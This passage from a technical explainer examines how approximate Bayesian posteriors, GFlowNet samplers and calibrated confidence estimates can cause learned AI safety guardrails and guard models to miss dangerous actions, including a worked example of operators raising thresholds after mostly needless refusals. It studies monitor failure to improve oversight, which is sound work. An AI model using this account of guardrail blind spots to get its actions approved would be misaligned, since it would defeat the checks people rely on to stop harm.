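(log [Ẑ · P_F(s) / (R(τ) · P_B(s | τ))])².

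P_F(s) is the probability that the GFlowNet makes the choices along path s. Ẑ is its learned estimate of the evidence. P_B(s | τ) is the probability that a second policy, which takes finished theories apart, would retrace s from τ. The loss includes this term because several paths can lead to the same graph, one for each order of adding its arrows. If the loss is zero on every path, the probabilities of the paths to τ add up to R(τ)/Ẑ, and the GFlowNet samples exactly from the posterior.

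### A theory that training never reaches

In practice, training covers only some of the paths. In the pump example, the rewards were 0.72 for a sound pump and 0.08 for a cracked one, so the exact posterior probability of a crack was 0.1. Suppose each theory has one path, and Ẑ has settled at a value that makes the loss on the sound-pump path zero. The table shows what happens as the GFlowNet assigns less and less probability to the crack.

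| Probability of the crack | Loss on its path | Average loss over the GFlowNet's own samples | Chance that 1,000 samples all miss it | Estimated risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (exact) | 0 | 0 | Almost 0 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 5.7 | 0.057 | 0.004% | 0.016 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.022 | 37% | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 49 | 0.005 | 90% | 0.010 |

From the second row to the last, the error grows but the average loss falls more than tenfold, because the GFlowNet so rarely samples the path on which it is wrong. If training never samples that path, the recorded loss is exactly zero. Ẑ is then 0.72 instead of 0.80, but in a real problem nobody knows the correct value.

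A single visit to the crack's path would produce a large correction. That visit would happen soon if there were only two theories, but it might never happen if there were more theories than any computer can list.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove how the error depends on what training covers. For trajectory balance, their theorem says

KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q) ≤ c · √(K · average loss).

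Here q is the GFlowNet's distribution over theories and p is the target. The number c is the sum of the differences between each path's probability under the forward policy and its probability under the target with the backward policy, and it is at most 2. K is the largest ratio, across all paths, of a path's share of c to the share of training spent on it.

In the third row of the table, c is 0.198, and half of it comes from the crack. If training uses the GFlowNet's own samples, it visits the crack 0.1% of the time, so K is 500. The bound is then 0.198 × √(500 × 0.022), or about 0.66, and the actual sum of the two divergences is 0.47. If training visits both paths equally often, K falls to 1 and the average loss rises from 0.022 to 11, so the bound for the same sampler doesn't change. If training never visits the crack, K is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

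More reassuringly, *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that the trajectory balance loss is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the sampler and its target, so minimizing the loss brings the sampler closer to the target. The pump example doesn't contradict this, because the loss recorded on a limited set of paths can differ from the loss over every path that matters.

Training can include paths that the GFlowNet would rarely sample on its own. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022), for example, defines its loss as an average over a distribution that gives every state some probability. Training can therefore reach any theory, but the chance of reaching a particular one may still be extremely small.

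A neural network may also give a sensible probability to a theory it never reached in training, because what it learns about one path affects its choices on others. Lazar Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, found that the functions GFlowNets learn have a structure that helps them generalize. They also found that GFlowNets are sensitive to training on paths they did not generate, although the reward they implicitly learn is robust to such changes. Adding unusual paths to the training data may therefore have drawbacks.

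### How closely trained samplers match known targets

Researchers can measure missing theories directly when there are few enough possible objects. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) used the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event. On a task that builds sets of items, a GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance learned to sample the target accurately. In a separate comparison of accuracy measures, the total variation distances they plotted were roughly a few percentage points for sets and 10 to 20 points for sequences.

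An error of a few percentage points would be excellent for many purposes but not for the hospital guardrail. Dropping the theory that the update stops the drug pumps gives a total variation distance of only 0.02, yet it was enough to change the verdict under two of the three rules.

The paper also shows that errors early in a path can do more damage than later ones. If a GFlowNet first chooses between mechanical and electrical explanations of a fault, a mistake in that choice affects the probability of every explanation that follows from it.

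Some errors come from the network's design. GFlowNets that build graphs often use graph neural networks, which cannot distinguish certain structures. If such a network represents two possible steps identically, it must give them equal probability. Da Silva and colleagues built cases in which one step led to a reward of 0.1 and the other to 0.9. The standard network gave each step a probability of 0.5 throughout training, while a version that also received information about the resulting graphs learned the right probabilities.

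A sampler can score well on common measures of success even when it leaves out a theory. One such measure, accuracy, is the average reward of the sampled objects divided by the average reward under the target, capped at 100%. In the pump example, a sampler that always returns "sound" has an average reward of 0.72, compared with 0.656 under the exact posterior, so it scores 100%. da Silva and colleagues found the same problem in trained samplers. Two variants that lacked a constraint needed for correct sampling scored 100% on both sets and bags, which are sets that allow repeats. Standard trajectory balance, whose samples matched the target distribution much more closely, scored 94% and 81%. The faulty variants also found more high-reward objects during training.

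As an alternative, they propose picking random small groups of objects and comparing the GFlowNet's relative probabilities within each group with the relative rewards. The results had a rank correlation with the total variation distance of 0.99 on sets and 0.90 on sequences, and took up to a thousand times less computation. But their implementation takes the groups from paths sampled by a fixed policy, so the groups will not include an explanation that this policy practically never reaches.

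*Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar et al., 2026) tests several losses on a four-dimensional grid. The reward is concentrated in 16 equal clusters, one near each corner. The table gives the total absolute difference between the sampled and target probabilities, averaged over five runs. This is twice the total variation distance, so it can't exceed 2.

| Training loss | 65,536 cells | 1,048,576 cells |
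|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 1.42 | 1.875 |
| Flow matching | 0.85 | 1.875 |
| Detailed balance | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Stabilized trajectory balance | 0.28 | 0.66 |

A sampler that found one of the 16 clusters and missed the other 15 would score exactly 1.875, and trajectory balance and flow matching got this score in all five runs. Their training loss had fewer sharp spikes on the larger grid than on the smaller one, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the samplers rarely visiting other clusters. Someone watching only for instability would therefore have had less reason to worry about the larger grid, where the samplers did worse.

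The results in the three lower rows are better than they look, because Lei and colleagues estimated the error from only 100,000 samples. That is too few to fill the larger grid's high-reward cells evenly, so even a perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.6 there. Detailed balance and subtrajectory balance, which compare probabilities over single steps or parts of a path, came close to that. Half of the stabilized version's training paths on the grid came from the known target, and a guardrail would not have that help.

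These results don't show that trajectory balance is generally worse. Malkin and colleagues found that it trained faster and better than flow matching and detailed balance in a broad set of experiments. Lei and colleagues started every run with log Ẑ = 0 instead of tuning it for each task, which may have disadvantaged trajectory balance.

*Avoid What You Know* (2026) describes a milder failure on a target distribution made of rings. A GFlowNet that occasionally took random steps could keep sampling from a region it had already learned well and misrepresent other high-probability regions as a result.

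Lei and colleagues also prove a way to certify a sampler. If 1,000 paths drawn from the target and 1,000 drawn from the GFlowNet all have a trajectory balance loss of at most 0.0001, then with 95% confidence the total variation distance is below about 0.03. Paths with a larger loss then make up less than 0.4% of the target, so a sampler that passes could not have lost the hospital's fault theory. But the GFlowNet is needed precisely because it is hard to draw paths from the target. When the target is unknown, Lei and colleagues use a store of the best objects found so far, and the certificate covers only those objects.

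### Causal graphs and explanations in words

Learning causal structure is closer to what Scientist AI would need, because each graph is a small theory of what causes what. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) compares the probability that each possible arrow is present under a sampler called DAG-GFlowNet with its probability under the exact posterior, and reports that the two match closely. Such comparisons are possible only for small problems, because the number of possible causal graphs grows from 29,281 with five variables to about 4 × 10^18 with ten.

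A sampler can include each arrow with the right probability and still sample the wrong theories. Suppose the exact posterior gives a 50% chance that two arrows are both present and a 50% chance that both are absent. A sampler that includes each arrow independently half the time matches both arrows' probabilities, but half of its graphs contain only one of the two arrows, which the exact posterior rules out. If harm requires both arrows, the sampler also estimates the risk at 25% instead of 50%.

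Researchers have applied the same idea to language models, where a hidden explanation connects a question to an answer. The reward of an explanation is the probability that the model gives it after the question, multiplied by the probability that the model then gives the answer. The model can calculate this reward for any one explanation, but it can't add up the rewards of all explanations because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^94 explanations of just 20 pieces. Training the model to sample explanations in proportion to their reward amortizes the search.

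Bengio and colleagues (2024) cite this work, together with the work on causal graphs, as a sign that their guardrail's posteriors may be feasible to estimate. Language models are useful because they already contain much prior knowledge. But no one can list all the explanations to check whether an important one is missing. Varied samples are only weak evidence that none is missing, because 20 samples may be 20 wordings of the same explanation. The exact target also depends on the language model's own probabilities, so if the model assigns the true explanation a very low probability, even a perfect sampler will almost never produce it.

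A sampler could also be trained to look for the cautious theory that the product rule needs, with a reward equal to a theory's posterior multiplied by the harm it predicts. In the hospital example, the fault theory has a posterior of only 2%, but it accounts for 0.018 of a total reward of 0.031, so a correct sampler would return it 58% of the time. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low temperature, which favours high rewards even more. At a temperature of one half, the sampler draws theories in proportion to the square of their rewards, and the fault theory's share rises to 77%. A sampler trained this way is less likely to neglect a dangerous theory just because it is improbable, but the theory's higher reward can have no direct effect until training reaches it.

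## How well deep networks' stated probabilities match reality

A learned guardrail would get its probability of harm from a deep network, even if its designers had trained the network towards an exact Bayesian answer. Researchers have compared the stated probabilities of image classifiers, language models and safety classifiers with actual outcomes. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) makes calibration an explicit objective in predicting robot collisions, because a risk score can guide a safety decision only if its numerical value is meaningful.

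### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by stated probability. For each bin, it plots the average stated probability against how often the event happened, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) · |observed frequency − average stated probability|.

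Suppose a guardrail rates 10,000 proposed actions, and investigators later establish which of them were harmful.

| Stated probability of harm | Actions | Average stated | Harmful | Observed frequency | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 9,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 1% | 0.81 points |
| 10–90% | 600 | 30% | 198 | 33% | 0.18 points |
| 90–100% | 400 | 95% | 360 | 90% | 0.20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is about 1.2%, which is excellent. But the guardrail's stated probabilities imply 9 harmful actions in the lowest bin, and there are 90. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) suggests the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for high-risk uses. Here the largest gap is five points, in the top bin, where the guardrail refuses the actions anyway.

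The error can be even more concentrated. If the guardrail gives each of 100 actions of one unfamiliar kind a 0.1% probability of harm and 90 of them are harmful, those 90 could be the only harmful actions in the lowest bin, and the ECE would still be 1.2%.

Weather forecasters have the same problem with extremes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that a forecast can pass standard calibration tests and still be unreliable for extreme events. To check for this, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares the number of extremes that occurred with the number the forecasts implied. The same ratio for the guardrail's lowest bin is 90 to 9, which makes the fault obvious.

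Checking very small probabilities takes a lot of data. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that n samples reveal little about probabilities far below 1/n. Suppose a guardrail assigns each of 1,000 actions a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm, and none does harm. That result has a 90% chance of occurring if the guardrail's estimate is right, but still a 37% chance if the real risk is ten times higher.

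Rounding also makes calibration difficult. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which studies a model that extracts information from police crash reports, proves a limit for models that output probabilities on a coarse scale. Suppose harm occurs once in 1,000 cases and a model outputs whole percentages. To be calibrated, it must output exactly 0% in at least 90% of cases, and none of those cases may be harmful. If one of them is, no risk threshold above zero will flag it.

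### Image classifiers

Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers of 2017 were often overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. An older five-layer design was less accurate, but its ECE was only 4.9%. For most of the datasets and networks they tested, the ECE was between 4% and 10%.

Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the networks learn by minimizing the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they give to the right answer. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, and some of its confident answers on new images are wrong. In one training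 run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss rose. Rescaling the 110-layer network's outputs by a single number reduced its ECE to 1.3%.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general trend for newer or more accurate networks to be worse calibrated, and vision transformers were among the best calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that some newer networks had a large expected calibration error (ECE) because they were underconfident. On ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, the newer ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4%, while a vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 3.8%. ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, which can matter more for a safety trigger.

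Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on 95 distorted versions of ImageNet, with 19 kinds of distortion at five levels each. As the distortion increased, the ECE rose for older networks and fell for newer ones. Distortion raised confidence relative to accuracy in every network, though less in the newer ones. Because the newer networks had started out underconfident, this shift brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Corrections fitted to ordinary images made calibration worse under the most severe distortions.

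The results for web photographs did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Guardrail designers therefore can't assume that good calibration on a standard benchmark will hold for the actions their agent proposes.

### Language models before and after post-training

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining on large amounts of text minimizes the log loss. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. If an event has a 30% chance, the expected log loss is 0.61 for a prediction of 30%, 0.76 for 10% and 0.79 for 60%. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks prefer.

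In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments to test how these stages affect calibration. They used models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. For each question, they drew 50 answers from the model, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

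Models with pretraining alone, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Three versions of Mistral 7B help to show why. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers), was much less well calibrated.

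Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its log loss by giving its top answer less probability whenever it is 70% confident. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They argue, with only partial proofs, that pretraining makes these easy improvements if the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer.

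A model usually can't do this if it has to reason its way to the answer. In the mathematics tests, written reasoning made even the pretrained models underconfident. On one set of school problems, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, although many samples disagreed with it.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes another way post-training can cause overconfidence. During training, developers often score answers with a separate network called a reward model, which tends to favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

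Confidence can also remain informative after post-training. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares three training methods on mathematics problems, measuring confidence before, during and after the reasoning. Reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence for choosing among finished solutions. On-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own output, gave the most useful confidence before reasoning began, but later in the reasoning higher confidence could mean a lower chance of being right. The probabilities from a guardrail that reasons before it answers might therefore be better or worse depending on when its confidence is measured.

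### Confidence stated in words

A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models this way on 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives a score of 0.1875.

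Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human tester with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. The Brier score also rewards knowing the answer, so these differences are not due to calibration alone.

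More reasoning seemed to improve GPT-5's score, which was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Nel (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* after testing five models on 300 prediction-market questions. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst ECE, at 39.5%.

That figure is probably too high. GPT-5.2 was asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but it gave only one number below 50%, even though 60% of the answers were "no". It seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead. If so, its average confidence was 80% and it was right 65% of the time, which is still clear overconfidence. The GPT-5 test is better evidence about the effect of reasoning effort, because it changed only that, while Nel compared different models.

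Models can be far more overconfident about difficult work. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They excluded 13 as unsuitable. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%).

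The ratings still helped rank the problems. A randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Someone could use such ratings to decide which problems to try first, but not as literal probabilities. Because the model listed only problems it rated at 50% or more, the test provides no evidence about the accuracy of low probabilities, which matter most for a guardrail.

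*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that models from six laboratories routinely gave 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6-sol rated almost all its answers in that range, while Fable 5's ratings were more spread out. Small models may do even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Their token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence did.

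Some of the measured calibration error comes from faulty tests. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The corrections reduced Gemini 3 Pro's measured calibration error from 56% to 49% on the full exam, and from 74% to 45% on the revised questions.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q as well, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

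reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. With a log-loss penalty instead, a model would score 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, but would average only 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 by giving an answer with an even chance of being right and honestly reporting 50% confidence.

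Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages to create uncertainty, then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 53% | 40% |
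| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 37% | 46% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3% | 21% |

With the ordinary reward, the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA equaled the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed certainty every time. The Brier penalty almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, it roughly halved calibration error compared with pretraining alone.

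In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) report that earlier training methods of this kind still leave models overconfident on unfamiliar data and can reduce their reasoning performance. Their method, which also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning, improved calibration without substantially reducing reasoning performance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that if a model states only a few levels of confidence before reinforcement learning begins, it rarely tries the others, so the reward can't reinforce them. An initial training stage with a wider range of confidence levels improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

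### Safety classifiers and rare events

Guard models, which are language models that screen requests and answers for harmful content, are the closest existing systems to a learned guardrail. Most output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and researchers calculate the probability of harm from the model's scores for those words. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for answers. Several models made most of their predictions with 90–100% confidence.

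Liu and colleagues also tested requests designed to get past safety measures. On these, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful requests a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a score of 92.8% means WildGuard misclassified at most about 13% of the requests. If both figures describe the same predictions, overconfidence can account for at most about 13 percentage points of the ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence.

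In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guard models on seven datasets. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 8.8% to 25.8%, but models with similar values could make very different errors.

| Guard model | Average ECE | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| NemoGuard | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 1.69 |

A guard that always gave a probability of 50% would have a log loss of 0.69. Llama Guard 4's average log loss was much higher because it gave some wrong labels extremely high probabilities. For example, giving the right label a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total for a single case.

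These averages don't show whether the guards missed harm or raised false alarms, but the results for individual datasets include both. On the BeaverTails dataset, ShieldGemma 27B ranked harmful answers fairly well but had an F1 score of only 28.5% at a threshold of 50%. This suggests it gave many harmful answers too low a probability. NemoGuard had an ECE of 30% on a set of harmless requests, where every mistake is a false alarm.

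LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues developed, estimates how probable a text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then applies Bayes' rule with equal priors. The choice of prior matters because harmful requests may be much rarer in use than in a test. If only 1% of requests are harmful and LLaDA-Guard's two estimates are accurate, a request it rates as 50% likely to be harmful has a 1% chance of being harmful.

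Running a reasoning-based guardrail several times on the same case may not reveal its uncertainty. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, had one such guardrail redo its reasoning on the same cases, and only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images changed. A safety rule that refers a case to a person when runs disagree would therefore refer few cases.

In Nel's forecasting test, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events a probability below 10%, averaging 5.4%. At that average, about two of them should have happened, but seven did. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that several earlier models were fairly well calibrated below 10% and overconfident mainly about events they considered likely. Neither result shows whether a stated probability of 0.1% is accurate.

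Researchers are also developing methods to estimate much smaller probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers model outputs with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. But the chance that a model produces a certain output is different from the chance that an action causes harm.

There is little direct evidence on how accurate stated probabilities of harm are. The guard-model tests compare probabilities with labels for text, not with whether harm followed. None of these studies tests whether actions with a stated 1-in-1,000 chance of harm cause harm about one time in 1,000.

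### Whether training makes overconfidence unavoidable

Miscalibration may be a persistent result of how networks learn. It appeared in image classifiers in 2017 and in leading language models in 2026, and rewards for honest confidence only partly removed it on unfamiliar questions. Alternatively, pretraining on a proper scoring rule may produce good calibration, which later training damages but could preserve. The comparison of Mistral models supports this second explanation, since calibration survived one kind of post-training but not another.

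Training with a proper scoring rule isn't enough to ensure calibration. The classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested also learned by minimizing log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, but they became overconfident by fitting their training images almost perfectly. The theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues concerns the loss on the questions used to test calibration, so it applies only if what the model learned in training carries over to those questions.

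Calibration also depends on which probability one measures. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often pretrained models gave each answer and found that these frequencies were well calibrated. But when Damani and colleagues asked a pretrained model to state its confidence, the ECE was 53%, so pretraining does not automatically teach a model to report its uncertainty in words.

For direct answers to familiar kinds of questions, the second interpretation has better support. But a guardrail would often need to assess unfamiliar actions, and the evidence for those is much less encouraging.

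Proper scoring rules also penalize errors on rare events only lightly. Stating 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in 1,000 raises the expected Brier penalty by less than one millionth, about 12,000 times less than stating 40% when the truth is 50%. With log loss, the increase for the rare-event error is only about 15 times smaller, so log loss is much better suited to learning small probabilities of harm.

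## When an overconfident posterior keeps a safety trigger silent

An overconfident posterior does not always make a system less safe. A safety trigger stays silent when it should fire only if four conditions hold together:

1. The error lowers the number that the trigger reads.
2. The error is large enough to carry that number across the threshold.
3. The action really is dangerous.
4. No other check stops it.

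### Which errors silence a trigger

An overly narrow posterior is dangerous only where the best guess is that the action is safe, because otherwise the narrowing raises the estimated risk. In the beam example, halving the posterior's width made failure under an 85-tonne load look much less likely. For a 110-tonne load, which is above the best estimate of the limit, the same change raised the estimated chance of failure from 84% to 97.5%, and a guardrail would refuse under either posterior.

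If the trigger is based on the width of the posterior, narrowing the posterior always lowers the value the trigger checks. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) describes a robot controller whose safety constraint depends on how uncertain its model is. The controller approximates a Gaussian process with a regression model that needs less computation. The paper warns that this model usually understates the uncertainty, so the constraint may no longer guarantee safety.

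The shape of the belief also matters. Suppose a delivery robot may cause at most 25 dollars of damage a day on average. One route leads to 10 dollars of damage on 95% of days and 400 dollars on the rest, an average of 29.50 dollars. A symmetric model centred on the usual damage puts the average at 10 dollars, well under the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) identifies this problem in systems that learn costs from people's comparisons. The standard model uses a symmetric cost distribution, so when the true costs have a long upper tail, it can misjudge whether the expected cost is within the limit.

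The further the exact risk is above the threshold, the larger the error needed to bring the estimate below it. If the risk threshold C is 2%, an approximation that halves every estimate makes the rule wrongly approve only actions with exact risks between 2% and 4%. Dropping a theory can do more damage, because it can reduce an estimate of 30% to almost nothing.

Some errors silence a trigger without causing harm. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) describe a car whose network gives equal probability to steering left and right around an obstacle. Their controller brakes and alerts the driver if less than 60% of the probability lies close to the chosen steering angle, so an even split would stop the car. An approximation that kept only the left-hand option would not trigger the brakes,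 but the car would still steer around the obstacle.

Other checks help only if they fail in different cases. If a guardrail and a second model each miss 5% of dangerous actions independently, 0.25% of those actions get past both. If they learned from the same data and lack the same theory, they could miss the same 5%.

### Why needless refusals get more attention

Suppose a guardrail assesses 10,000 actions a month. Twenty are dangerous, each with a 5% chance of causing harm. The guardrail refuses 300 actions, including ten of the dangerous ones, and approves the other ten dangerous ones.

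Each refusal affects someone who wanted the action, so staff have a reason to review it. They find that 290 of the 300 refusals, or 97%, were needless. The ten mistaken approvals are among 9,700 that nobody has a reason to question. A random check of 100 approvals has about a 10% chance of including any of the ten, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the danger.

Outcomes are weak evidence too. In 60% of months, none of the ten dangerous actions causes harm. When an accident does happen, it doesn't prove that the guardrail made a mistake, because even correct estimates allow for some accidents. If the average estimated risk of the 9,700 approved actions was 0.01%, about one accident a month was expected.

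The operators therefore see hundreds of needless refusals and few accidents, which gives them a reason to raise the threshold. An assistant that stops asking questions may be even harder to detect, because its user will probably welcome the change.

### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues (2026) define a property, epistemic caution, that limits confident errors. For a small number ρ, a predictor fails on a question if its probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the exact posterior probability is more than ρ away from that extreme. With ρ = 0.02, for example, the predictor fails if it gives harm a probability below 1% when the exact posterior probability is above 2%. A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of questions on which it fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

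For low estimates, the predictor fails at some ρ if and only if the exact probability is more than twice its estimate, so checking every ρ requires only that comparison. In the hospital example, the exact average risk was 0.031 and the overconfident estimate was 0.011. The predictor fails at ρ = 0.03 but not at ρ = 0.02, because 0.011 is slightly more than half of 0.02. A designer who checked only ρ = 0.02, the risk threshold, would miss an error that caused a wrong approval.

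Bengio and colleagues prove that the Scientist AI predictor has this property by assuming that its answers converge to those of the exact posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions it receives in use. A failure requires an error larger than ρ/2, so the share of failures must vanish too. To rule out failures for a one-in-a-million risk, the proof needs errors smaller than half a millionth. Bengio and colleagues do not prove that the answers converge or say how fast this happens.

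They acknowledge that the predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions after any finite amount of training. They compare this to an established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests it under unfamiliar conditions.

A predictor that rarely fails can still fail in every case that matters. If it fails on one question in 10,000 and one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, it could fail on every dangerous proposal.

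### Approving actions with a margin

Bengio and colleagues propose a conservative margin to allow for approximation error. If the estimate is within δ of the exact probability, then an estimate below C − δ guarantees that the exact probability is below the risk threshold C. The table shows an example with C = 0.02.

| Largest error δ | Approve estimates below |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 0.005 | 0.015 |
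| 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | No estimate is low enough |

An error of five percentage points makes the guardrail refuse everything here, though the same error would be small in a weather forecast. The margin is useful only if the error is smaller than the risk the guardrail is meant to limit.

In the hospital example, the approximation understated the risk by 0.02, as much as the threshold itself. A margin large enough to cover this error would lower the limit to zero, so the rule would approve nothing. A margin of 0.01 would lower the limit to 0.010 and stop this update, whose estimated risk was 0.011, but it might not stop other updates whose risk was understated by the same amount.

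Measuring risk in log-odds, as the newer guardrail does, suits small probabilities better. If every estimate is within a factor of two of the exact risk, the guardrail can approve anything with an estimated risk below half the threshold, however low the threshold is. But a large error causes the same problem. The hospital update would add 1.85 to the log-odds of harm under the exact posterior, but only 0.77 under the overconfident one. The error of 1.08 exceeds the threshold of 1, so a margin that covered it would again block everything. If the approximation drops a theory entirely, the exact risk can exceed the estimate by any factor.

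The designer also has to know δ, which is difficult because nobody can calculate the exact posterior for comparison. The formal version of the rule requires the error to be below δ only with high probability, so the margin may be too small for a few questions. Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating the predictor's error and adapting the threshold to it, but leave this to future work.

A system that learns continuously starts each approximate update from its previous approximate posterior, so its errors can accumulate. *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches* (Wang and Gorodetsky, 2025) proves bounds on the total error in terms of the error added at each update. Under mild assumptions, the total stays bounded if the errors at each update do. One set of bounds doesn't require the exact posterior and can often be estimated in practice.

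Their bounds cover total variation distance, among other measures. If this distance is at most 0.005, the averaged risk of harm can be wrong by at most 0.005, which would provide a value for δ. A small distance does not limit the error in the worst-case rule in this way, because that rule can depend on a single improbable theory.

An update can shrink or magnify an earlier error. Suppose the exact prior probability that a pump is cracked is 0.2, but the system uses 0.1. If the pump passes its test, the correct posterior is 0.10 and the system's is 0.047, so the error falls from 0.1 to about 0.05. If the pump fails, the correct posterior is 0.6 and the system's is 0.4, so the error doubles. Failure was the less probable result. Wang and Gorodetsky's bounds on how much an update can magnify an error also depend on the probability of the new data.

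### Choosing among many proposals

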